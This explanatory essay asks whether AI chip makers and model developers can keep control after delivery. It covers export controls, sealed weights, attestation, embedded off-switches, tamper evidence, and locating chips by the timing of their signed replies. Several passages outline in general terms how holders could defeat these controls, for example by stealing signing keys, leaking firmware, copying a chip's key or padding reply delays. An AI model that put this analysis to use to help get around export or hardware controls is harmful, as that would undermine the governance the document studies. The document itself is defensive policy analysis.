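# Can a supplier keep control of AI chips or model weights after delivery?

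## What is delivered and what control means after delivery

Retained control is any power a supplier still has over a chip or model once the customer holds it. Companies that make AI chips, rent out computing capacity or train AI models sometimes want it for commercial reasons. For example, a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not want a customer to copy it. Governments also have reasons to want it, such as enforcing export controls. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. They work only if a chip stays with the approved user, and the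 rules by themselves provide no way to check whether it does (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Recent American proposals to track chips target diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that the export terms do not allow.

### Chips, weights and keys

An AI chip is a processor designed for the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require. Many descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images. The chips sit in servers, such as one that Google Cloud certifies for running its Gemini models on a customer's own site. It has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in a Dell chassis, two general-purpose Intel processors, two terabytes of working memory, storage drives, network adapters, an embedded controller for managing the machine, and six 2,800-watt power supplies. Developers of the largest models link far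 more chips into a single cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example.

Firmware is low-level software, stored on the chip or its circuit board, that operates between the hardware and the operating system. It starts the device and controls how fast the device runs and what it may load. Many ideas for controlling chips remotely depend mainly on who can change the firmware.

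An AI model consists of a design, which fixes how numbers combine, and the model weights, which are the numbers themselves. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers after each error. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but Sastry and colleagues note that inference for millions of users adds up to the larger share of AI computing. They also note that adjusting a trained model usually takes much less computation than the original training, so somebody with a readable copy can change how the model behaves for far less than its developer paid to train it.

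Model weights take up little storage for what they cost. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and each drive in the Google-certified server holds 15.36 terabytes.

The usual way to protect such a file is to encrypt it, which scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. This works well while the file is stored or sent over a network, but protecting the weights is harder while the model is running. As elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a computer must decrypt data before it can work on them, and the operating system and administrators' tools can then reach the memory that holds the readable weights. Confidential computing is an attempt to prevent this by running the program in a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it.

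A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key and the message to compute a string of digits, and anyone who has the public key can check that string against the message. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the message or signed it with a different key. A manufacturer can store its public key permanently in a chip and design the chip to reject firmware without a valid signature, so that only the manufacturer, and not the chip's owner, can change the firmware.

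A device can also sign a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which a remote party then checks, a process called attestation. Attestation is reliable only if the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its secret key, is secure, because an attacker who copies that key can send false reports in the chip's name. O'Gara and colleagues therefore grade physical protection by what it achieves. Tamper-proof measures defeat every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant ones make an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident seals do not prevent tampering, but they let an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply.

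### Five forms of supply

A customer who wants AI capability can end up holding anything from a password to a warehouse of hardware.

A customer using the supplier's cloud sends requests over a network and receives answers. The supplier may offer a model or bare chips on which customers run their own programs. Either way, the supplier keeps the machines and can collect information about their use. Ansari lists what cloud companies already record for billing and fraud detection: the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. He rates this monitoring as deployable today but notes that each company sees only its own machines.

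When a supplier runs a data centre in the customer's country, the machines are there but the supplier's staff and software still control them. The nearest commercial product is smaller. Google Cloud sells Google Distributed Cloud as a "fully managed" system for customers' premises, ranging from a single server to hundreds of racks. It can be connected to Google or air-gapped, meaning cut off from all outside networks. Even without an administrator's password, the customer's side gains some physical control over the machines, because the building, the power line and the police are local.

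With sealed weights, the developer delivers the model itself in encrypted form and releases the key only to hardware that passes attestation. Google sells Gemini in roughly this form. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the certified server while Google supplies and manages the software, although Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the same hardware "Google-managed". A Google technician installs the software on site, and the model then runs inside a protected virtual machine that customers query through a local interface. The server must stay in constant contact with Google. If contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down until it is restored. The arrangement also depends on Intel's attestation service, which the customer must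 subscribe to.

In Nvidia's April 2026 announcement, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck presents the protection as a benefit to customers because it hides their prompts from "infrastructure operators". On a customer's own premises, the customer is the infrastructure operator, so the hardware has to hide Google's weights from the customer.

Readable weights are unencrypted model weights. Some developers publish them for anyone to download (these are open-weight models), and a developer could also give them to one customer under contract. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends open-weight models to governments because no vendor can withdraw them, and because a government can modify them and run them on air-gapped machines without the vendor's involvement.

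Finally, a customer can buy chips outright and run anything on them. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can generally prevent everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. This applies to the manufacturer too. The H100 already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power, according to Ansari, but their designers meant them for debugging, and a sale alone does not give Nvidia the readings.

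A single delivery can combine these forms. The buyer of the Gemini server owns its eight GPUs outright but holds the model on them only in sealed form. Google's control over its weights therefore depends on protections inside chips that Intel and Nvidia made and the customer owns.

### Five powers

Control over a delivered chip is better treated as five separate powers than as one, because a mechanism that gives a supplier one of them may not provide the others.

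Observing use means learning what the customer is doing with the item and how much. Checking compliance means getting evidence about one promise, for instance that a chip is still in Malaysia, and the supplier may learn nothing else. Limiting use means restricting what the item does or how fast, while it goes on working. Ending use means stopping the item, perhaps reversibly. Recovering or destroying the item means getting it back or making it permanently useless, and for an encrypted file, destroying every copy of the key is enough. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms under monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring matches observing use, verification matches checking compliance, and enforcement covers the other three powers. Those three are worth separating because a customer will feel very differently about a speed limit and a device that can wreck its data centre.

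The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way of knowing where exported chips are, whether by inspection, sworn statement or a signal from the chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), it would not allow anyone to disable a chip found in the wrong place. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has said he will propose a stricter law under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. The stricter law would make it possible to limit or end a chip's use, as well as check its location.

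By default, that is with no extra tracking, licensing or inspection scheme, and for as long as nobody has broken the protections that come with the product, a supplier keeps these powers:

| Form of supply | Observe use | Check compliance | Limit use | End use | Recover or destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to recover |
| Supplier-run data centre in the customer's country | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the supplier keeps its access | Only if the host state permits removal |
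| Sealed weights on the customer's machines | Partly: whether the system is running, little about its use | Yes, for the hardware and software state | Yes, through the software supplied | Yes, by refusing the key or further approval | Weights: in effect, by withholding every key. Hardware: no |
| Readable weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chips sold outright | No | No | No | No | No |

The entry on observing sealed weights is the least certain. A contact signal shows Google that a server is on, and the attestation shows what software it runs. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* promises buyers of on-site Gemini a flat licence per server "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". This is a marketing claim about metering, and an outsider would need to see what the software transmits before relying on it.

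"No" in the last two rows refers to what a supplier can do without the customer's help. Contracts and licences still apply, and a court may enforce them. Sastry and colleagues describe contracts, intellectual property and criminal law as society's main defence against unwanted copying, but say they are far from perfect, especially across borders.

Suppliers can also add to the default. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported at the end of November 2026 that Nvidia would require some overseas neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery. For the customers affected, these steps change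 the "no" under checking to a "yes" but leave the other columns unchanged. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply.

### The supplier and its government

If a supplier keeps control after delivery, a government that can give the supplier orders can use that control too. On 12 June 2026, three days after the American developer Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, that it disagreed with what it understood to be the reason, and that it was complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic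 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Because Anthropic could not reliably verify each user's nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had added a filter that diverts certain requests to an older model.

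Anthropic held the technical power throughout, but someone else decided when to use it. A foreign customer who assessed the risk only from the company's contract and good intentions would have misjudged it. A supplier's promise never to use an off-switch (any mechanism by which someone other than the owner can stop a delivered chip or model) therefore protects a customer less than the absence of one. The customers in this case had only cloud access and held no chips or weights themselves. The same order could also disable sealed weights that need regular contact with their developer, but not readable weights already on a customer's disk.

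A supplier's government may force it to keep serving a customer as well as to cut one off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* discusses a US threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against an AI vendor, and interprets it as a claim that the state may commandeer a service essential to defence regardless of the vendor's wishes. The customer's government has authority over any machines on its soil, including those that a foreign supplier runs.

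### Why chips and weights differ

A chip can be in only one place, and the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. Readable weights are information, so once someone has downloaded the file, others can reshare it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues, borrowing the term, call this the "copy problem". They rate computing hardware "high" for excludability, the ease of keeping people from using a thing, and trained models only "medium". A developer can keep a model's weights private for years, but it has no comparable means of getting them back once others have copied them.

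Chips also age. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of around three years, or an upgrade cycle of about two. They did not measure this, but use it to argue about how long attackers have to find a weakness. Old chips can run for longer than their owners want to keep them. If the assumption is roughly right, though, a customer who breaks with its supplier holds an asset that loses value each year, and the supplier can put pressure on the customer without any electronic controls by refusing the next delivery. A copy of the weights does not wear out. Newer models may overtake it, but it keeps the capabilities it had when it was copied.

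A failed control therefore does more damage with weights than with chips. If a control on chips fails for one shipment in twenty, it still holds for the other nineteen, and the manufacturer can fix the weakness in the next generation. If sealed weights leak in readable form from one server, even for an hour, the developer loses control of that model everywhere.

Weights need chips to run on, so a chip supplier has some indirect influence over the scale at which copied models are used. Sastry and colleagues point out that serving millions of people takes large data centres, but one copy of a model can run on relatively little computing power, which makes the machine running it extremely difficult to find. A country short of chips might be unable to offer a copied model to its whole population but could still run it for a few hundred people in a ministry.

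## The argument that possession defeats control

A supplier's control over sealed weights, and any tracking or licensing it adds to chips, lasts only as long as nobody breaks the protections, and sceptics expect somebody will. Rohlf (2024), a critic of proposals to restrict AI chips through their own hardware, compares the idea to digital rights management, the locks that film and game companies put on the copies they sell. The buyer has the copy and can spend as long as they like trying to break the lock.

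Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: A control can act only through the delivered item or through something the holder still needs from outside.

Premise 2: The holder has unlimited time with the item and unlimited physical access to it.

Premise 3: Whatever the maker built into the item, the holder can remove.

Conclusion: Control lasts only as long as the holder allows.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. The premises about time, access and removal cover only controls inside the item, not what the holder still needs from outside. The argument also requires the premise that the holder can do without anything the supplier still provides. Sceptics seldom state this premise, and for many customers it is the easiest one to doubt.

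### Do the premises hold?

The claim that control must act through the item or through the holder's needs is nearly right. A supplier that relied on sending a stop signal could do nothing once the holder disconnected the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects that approach because no signal reliably reaches a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. It proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving fresh permission, so disconnecting a chip would not keep it running, and the holder would have to alter it. But a government can also punish the holder without touching the chip, for example with sanctions, and the claim overlooks this. One could count a foreign government's goodwill among the things the holder still needs, but then it is much harder to believe that the holder can do without all of them.

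The holder of an AI chip has limited time to defeat a control while the chip is still useful for frontier development. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which studies a processor and protective casing that would check how a chip is used, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. A holder who needed that long to defeat a control would have chips that the leading developers were already replacing, though the chips would still be useful for smaller jobs.

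The slow replacement of uncontrolled chips also works against the supplier. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs, so they expect controlled chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace uncontrolled ones at the frontier. Until then, a holder may be able to use uncontrolled chips instead of defeating the controls. Rohlf objects that controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently fast chip has them, because an adversary will get the computing power it wants in the easiest way available.

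Security measures can limit a holder's physical access if somebody enforces them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checks between parties that distrust each other, requires guards, access controls and inspection for its scheme. These would ensure that people install and wire the devices correctly, without anyone having to examine the silicon in depth. This helps when the holder has agreed to the guards, but a host state that sends them away regains unlimited access.

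There is a good deal of evidence that holders can remove the controls makers build in. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours such controls, concedes that commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Petrie and Aarne say the same of Nvidia's confidential computing, and think hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does. They count only four devices with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, but Petrie and Aarne are unsure how well they would withstand an attack by a state. A sealed casing for an AI chip would also have to let out a great deal of heat.

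Removing a control, however, helps the holder only if the chip still works afterwards. Petrie's embedded off-switch relies on this by scattering thousands of small circuits across the chip, each doing a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to get past most of these circuits, on every chip, without damaging the parts around them, whereas someone attacking a computer system normally needs to succeed only once. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of the circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

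This analysis comes from the chip's designer, and nobody has built the chip. Ansari says such off-switches still need research and development. He also doubts that Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per circuit leaves enough room for the defences that makers of smart cards and payment terminals have had to add. Petrie's design gives reason to think that removing the off-switches could be made very laborious, but a determined laboratory might still succeed.

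The remaining unstated premise is that the holder can do without the supplier. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests making a firmware update a condition of the warranty and of favourable treatment for future export applications. A holder may also need security fixes, replacement parts or new keys. A customer can stockpile spare parts, but not next year's chips. The prospect of future sales gives the supplier strong leverage if the next generation is much better and nobody else sells its equal. It gives little leverage over a country that is building its own industry, and none over a customer whom the supplier's government has already barred from buying.

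### What a defeat costs

A removable control may still stay in place if removing it costs more than it brings in. Makers of smart cards already compare the cost of an attack with its reward. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) notes that attacks on hardware usually require more knowledge and equipment than attacks on software, so their cost may exceed the reward. For AI chips, whether removal is worthwhile depends heavily on how its cost grows with the number of chips.

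In a hypothetical case, a holder has 10,000 chips, each worth $10,000 more without the control, so removing it from all of them is worth $100 million. A method that costs $10 million to develop and $100 a chip to apply would cost $11 million in total, leaving the holder $89 million ahead. A method that needs no development but costs $15,000 a chip would lose $5,000 on each one, so a larger fleet would increase the total loss.

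Defeating the control is profitable when n(v − c) is greater than F, where n is the number of chips, v is the extra value of a chip without the control, c is the cost of defeating the control on each chip, and F is the one-off cost of finding the method. If F is $10 million, v is $10,000 and c is $100, the holder needs at least 1,011 chips to profit. If c is greater than v, defeating the control is unprofitable for any number of chips.

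The result changes considerably with the assumptions, all of them invented for illustration except the $30,000 value, explained below:

| Case | Value gained | Cost | Holder's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off method, 10,000 chips | $100 million | $11 million | +$89 million |
| Same method, 1,000 chips | $10 million | $10.1 million | −$0.1 million |
| Same method, 10,000 chips, but ready only 2.7 years into a three-year working life | $10 million | $11 million | −$1 million |
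| Same method, 10,000 chips, with a 20% risk of a $500 million penalty | $100 million | $111 million, including the expected penalty | −$11 million |
| $15,000 a chip, 10,000 chips | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| $15,000 a chip, 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000 more without the control | $300 million | $150 million | +$150 million |

The last row shows a problem with severe controls, which is that the holder will spend more to remove them. Removing a control that slows a chip gains the holder only the difference in speed, while removing one that has stopped the chip gains the chip's whole value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, and at that price it is well worth spending $15,000 a chip to defeat a control that has stopped it. The holder won't spend more than the price of an uncontrolled chip from somewhere else, whether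 smuggled or domestic.

Some adversaries will not be seeking a profit. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly against a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to spend, and aimed to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 per chip, over three times the H100 price above. A project that badly wanted the chips and could not buy others might pay that much. The obstacle would be the skilled work each chip requires and the time this takes.

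The worst attack for a designer is therefore one that works on every chip once somebody has found it. Rohlf wants the attacker's cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. He contrasts a software flaw shared by every chip, which makes the attack very cheap, with a design that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each one. Petrie's firmware paper also treats cheap, repeatable attacks as the most important ones to stop. Petrie adds that if the manufacturer ever releases a faulty version of the firmware, chips whose owners refuse later updates may remain vulnerable permanently.

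Some attacks need to succeed only once to defeat the controls on many chips, and several of these do not depend on possessing a chip. In Petrie's embedded design, a thief who stole the private key used to approve chips could approve any number of them. Putting 10,000 security circuits on each chip would not help, because every circuit would accept approvals made with the stolen key. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to act together to use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar danger with a casing whose destruction would leave the chip without its essential firmware. A single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak a copy of the firmware that worked on all of an adversary's devices. Ansari considers the more serious threat from states to be a hidden weakness inserted during design, packaging or manufacture,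 since it would spread through a whole production run.

The possession argument is therefore partly misdirected, because it concentrates on physical tampering by the holder, which is slow and must be repeated for each chip. The defeats that scale best may begin in the supplier's own offices and factories. If one of them relied on a hardware flaw that no update could fix, the supplier would have to replace the chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A holder who benefited from the flaw would also have no reason to return the chips.

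### Preventing, detecting and deterring

A control that relies on prevention fails once the holder can get past it, and the argument so far has assumed that this is true of every control. Prevention means making interference fail, or making it destroy whatever the holder wanted. A control can also rely on detection, which means someone else learns of the interference, perhaps weeks later, or on deterrence, which means the holder could interfere but decides not to because of the consequences.

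*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) separates tamper evidence from tamper responsiveness, in which the chip reacts to interference by erasing its secrets or destroying itself. It calls for further research before anyone relies on either for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne say tamper evidence is probably easier to build because it needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery.

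Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on how openly the holder is willing to cheat. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and says tamper-evident chips may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Petrie and Aarne agree for covert adversaries, who want to avoid discovery. They argue that if a promise about future use is to bind a holder who is willing to break it openly, the device must be able to disable the chip before the holder gets past its protections.

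Detection works well against large-scale interference. Suppose a holder has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 50 at random. If the seals reveal every alteration, the inspector has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the holder has altered only ten chips, the chance is about 5%. Imperfect seals can still be useful for the same reason. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people could defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do this across a large fraction of a data centre without anybody noticing.

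Detection deters the holder only if someone is willing to impose a penalty and the holder cares about it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concentrates on detection and makes the large assumption that retaliation can then deter the attacks. In the illustrative case, a 20% chance of losing $500 million turned an $89 million gain into an expected loss of $11 million. If the holder believes that the supplier will never give up such a valuable customer, the expected penalty is close to zero and defeating the control is profitable again.

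A control that only delays misuse can also be worth having. Each month that stolen chips sit idle uses up part of their working life and gives the supplier's government more time to find them. Delay helps less if the supplier keeps shipping chips with the same weakness, because the holder can reuse its method of defeating the control on every later delivery.

### Thief, customer, operator and state

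Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Asking who will have the item is more useful to a supplier deciding what to deliver, so the table applies the premises to four possible holders of chips.

| Holder | Unlimited time and access? | Able to remove the control? | Able to do without the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Full access, but pursuit may cut the time short | Unlikely for a small gang; possible for a large secret project | Yes for warranty and future sales; no if the chip needs fresh permission |
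| Customer | Yes, unless the contract provides for inspection | Mostly limited to weaknesses in software and firmware | No, while it wants support and new chips |
| Data-centre operator | Daily access, but the chips' owners and tenants may notice interruptions | Similar to a customer, with more technical staff | No, while its business depends on new chips and clients' trust |
| Host state | Yes, and it can order others to open the doors | Most likely, given specialised laboratories | Depends on its other sources of chips and its exposure to retaliation |

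The possession argument is weak when applied to customers and operators. Ansari expects commercial firms to look mainly for flaws in firmware or licence checks, which chipmakers can in principle address with existing techniques. These firms also have a business to lose. The argument is stronger when applied to a well-funded thief, who has no relationship with the supplier to protect, but such a thief cannot openly ask for whatever permission the chip requires.

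Control is difficult to keep when the attacker is the host state. Petrie's main design target is a secret billion-dollar project, and Petrie calls a state openly unlocking chips the "ambitious" threat model. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that might extend to state-level attackers, but list it among the open challenges. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. For states, he therefore proposes the lower standard that interference should leave evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for evidence that a country has misused nuclear material. But the agency works with the consent of the states it inspects, and a state that has decided to seize foreign chips may well withdraw its consent.

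A supplier also cannot plan for only one row of the table. Even a reliable customer's chips are on some state's territory, and in a crisis that state can take them over. The customer's wish for next year's model would then have little effect, because the customer would no longer be making the decision.

### Readable weights

The argument is nearly sound for weights the holder can read. The holder chooses the software that runs the file, so there is no built-in lock to remove, and the file needs no licence, repairs or connection to the developer. Time also favours the holder, because a copy never wears out. Ansari adds that developers cannot patch open-weight models after release, and that others can remove or forge records of a model's origin.

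Weights also lack the protection that chips get from the cost of breaking into each one. Suppose that a developer has placed encrypted weights on 1,000 servers, that breaking into any one of them costs $1 million, and that a readable copy of the model is worth $100 million to the holder. Removing a hardware control from all 1,000 servers would cost the holder $1 billion. To get the weights, it needs to break into only one server, for $1 million, and can then copy the file to as many machines as it likes. In terms of the earlier formula, the holder has to defeat the protection only once, however strong it is on the other 999 servers.

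Detection comes too late for the same reason. An inspector who samples 50 servers will probably miss the one that the holder opened, and an inspector who finds it cannot retrieve the copies. Deterrence can still work before the copying happens, if the holder fears a lawsuit or wants the developer's next model. These concerns are more likely to deter a company that sells software in the developer's home market than a ministry that is content with the copy it already has.

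## Proving a chip's identity and location

A supplier that cannot get a chip back may still be able to learn where it is. To locate the chip remotely, the verifier (whoever does the checking) must first know that a reply comes from that chip and not from another computer imitating it. Attestation provides evidence of this. The verifier can then put an upper limit on the chip's distance by timing the reply.

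### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation starts in the factory and works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key in the chip. It also issues a certificate, a small signed file confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a challenge, which is a long random number that the verifier has never used before.
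3. The chip measures the software it has loaded. A measurement is a short string computed from the software, and changing even one character of the software produces a different string.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurements together, using its secret key, and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate with the maker's own public key. It confirms that the reply contains the challenge it has just sent, and compares the measurements with those of approved software.

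The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise a holder could record a chip's reply, change the firmware, and present the recording later.

Nvidia runs a Remote Attestation Service for its own GPUs. A program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to the service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates with each firmware build and returns a pass or a fail. A government that receives only this result has to trust Nvidia's service as well as the chip.

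A pass means that whatever answered this challenge could use the chip's key, and that the measurements it signed match approved firmware. As long as nobody has extracted the key, the chip itself answered. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Petrie, the designer of the embedded off-switch, as saying that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die, the piece of silicon itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. The article adds that a motivated attacker with highly specialised tools may still try.

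Passing attestation does not show how a chip is being used. As Nvidia describes them, the measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the customer's own programs. If one company in Kuala Lumpur used a chip to design drugs and another rented an identical chip over the internet to a military laboratory abroad, both chips would pass with the same measurements. Attestation by itself also does not show where a chip is, because a genuine chip with approved firmware can produce a valid signature anywhere in the world.

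### From delay to distance

The simplest way to locate a chip would be to have it report its own position, as a phone does. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the AI policy research institute IAPS, compares this with other methods. GPS can be accurate to within a few metres, but its signals are easy to fake and may not reach a chip inside a data centre. A verifier can also infer a position from internet addresses or nearby radio transmitters, often to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but these systems have a long history of abuse. IAPS prefers timing how long the chip takes to reply, because a dishonest holder would find this harder to manipulate, even though the errors range from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method.

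The timing method uses landmarks, which are servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, starts a clock, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal has to travel out and back, each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

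greatest possible distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

A company might have permission to keep its chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If a chip answers the landmark in 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres of Singapore, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is ruled out because it is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

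The circle also covers Singapore and a large part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, so the reply does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia. A second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, would narrow the area. If the chip answered it within a millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of the city, which would rule out Singapore.

For export control, it may be enough to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country. IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add that ability as soon as possible. Showing this is much easier than finding an unknown chip anywhere in the world, which IAPS treats as a hard problem with several unsolved parts.

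### Why delay cannot hide a distant chip

The time a landmark measures is the signal's travel time plus any delays, such as congestion, detours, the chip's own computation and deliberate waiting. Because these delays can only add to the time the signal needs to cover the distance, the chip's true position is always inside the circle.

If a holder in Kuala Lumpur delayed the reply from 6 to 30 milliseconds, the circle's radius would grow from 600 to 3,000 kilometres, and the verifier could no longer rule out Shenzhen. A holder in Shenzhen also gains nothing by delaying, because its replies are already too slow. IAPS therefore recommends a fixed time limit. If a reply takes longer, the verifier cannot rule out the forbidden country and the chip does not pass. At 200 milliseconds the radius is 20,000 kilometres, about half the Earth's circumference, so the circle covers the whole planet.

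A chip that is where its owner says it is can also fail a location check, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS describes data that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, by way of Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is 7,500 kilometres. It also gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. With a delay that long, measurements from a landmark in Shanghai could not narrow down the location of a chip in Seoul.

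How much delay a verifier can tolerate depends on how close the nearest forbidden place is. Here are the limits for three pairs of cities, first for signals in fibre and then for the fastest signal that physics allows:

| Landmark | City to rule out | Approximate distance | Limit for fibre | Limit for light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
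| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Ruling out a whole country takes a stricter limit on reply time than ruling out one city. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore would need a reply in under 20 milliseconds to rule out Hainan. IAPS expects several landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it thinks a single landmark might cover no more than one metropolitan area or subregion.

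### What the method assumes

The first assumption, that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre, can fail because a radio or satellite link can carry them at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier can allow for this by using 150 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip. The radius of the circle around Singapore then grows from 600 to 900 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen, and no holder can beat the limit by finding a faster connection. However, more chips that are where they should be will fail the check. After some experiments with real connection times, IAPS suspects that this could happen in more than half of cases, though careful calibration might reduce the number.

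Some methods aim for more precision by estimating the chip's most likely position from typical internet delays, but they give up the guarantee that the true position lies inside the circle. IAPS cites an experiment in which Gill and colleagues (2010) shifted such estimates by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. The less precise circle is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a chip is outside China.

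The method also depends on the same root of trust as attestation. If someone copied a chip's key into another device, that device could sit beside the landmark and answer for the chip, and the response time would reflect the device's location instead of the chip's.

The verifier has to know where the landmarks are and be able to trust them. IAPS cites Jiang and colleagues (2021), who found that interfering with a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks near the forbidden country give the most precise estimates, but they are also the easiest for its agents to reach.

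The chip also takes time to produce a signature. If this took 2 milliseconds, it would add 200 kilometres to the circle's radius. The verifier could subtract an allowance for this time, but a chip that worked faster than the allowance would then appear closer than it was. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which any device could produce the signature.

Using CNAS's three levels of hostility, IAPS thinks an imperfect verification system would deter cautious companies and probably also those willing to cheat secretly. It does not expect the system to stop an openly hostile state. Such a state would have to build and maintain a system for deceiving the verifier, which would raise its costs, and it might sometimes make a mistake. IAPS did not test these judgements about incentives on real smugglers.

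### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler can avoid the location check by never connecting the chip to a network. The check only yields evidence about chips that reply, so it requires a list of the chips that should reply. IAPS recommends a central registry that records each chip's identity, buyer and intended location.

Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips in Malaysia and 9,600 of them respond to the Singapore landmark in time. The other 400 might be broken, in storage, on an air-gapped network, behind a poor connection or in China. Verification can't distinguish these cases, but it lets an inspector ask to see 400 chips by serial number instead of all 10,000. For the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few inspectors, this may be the most useful result of location verification.

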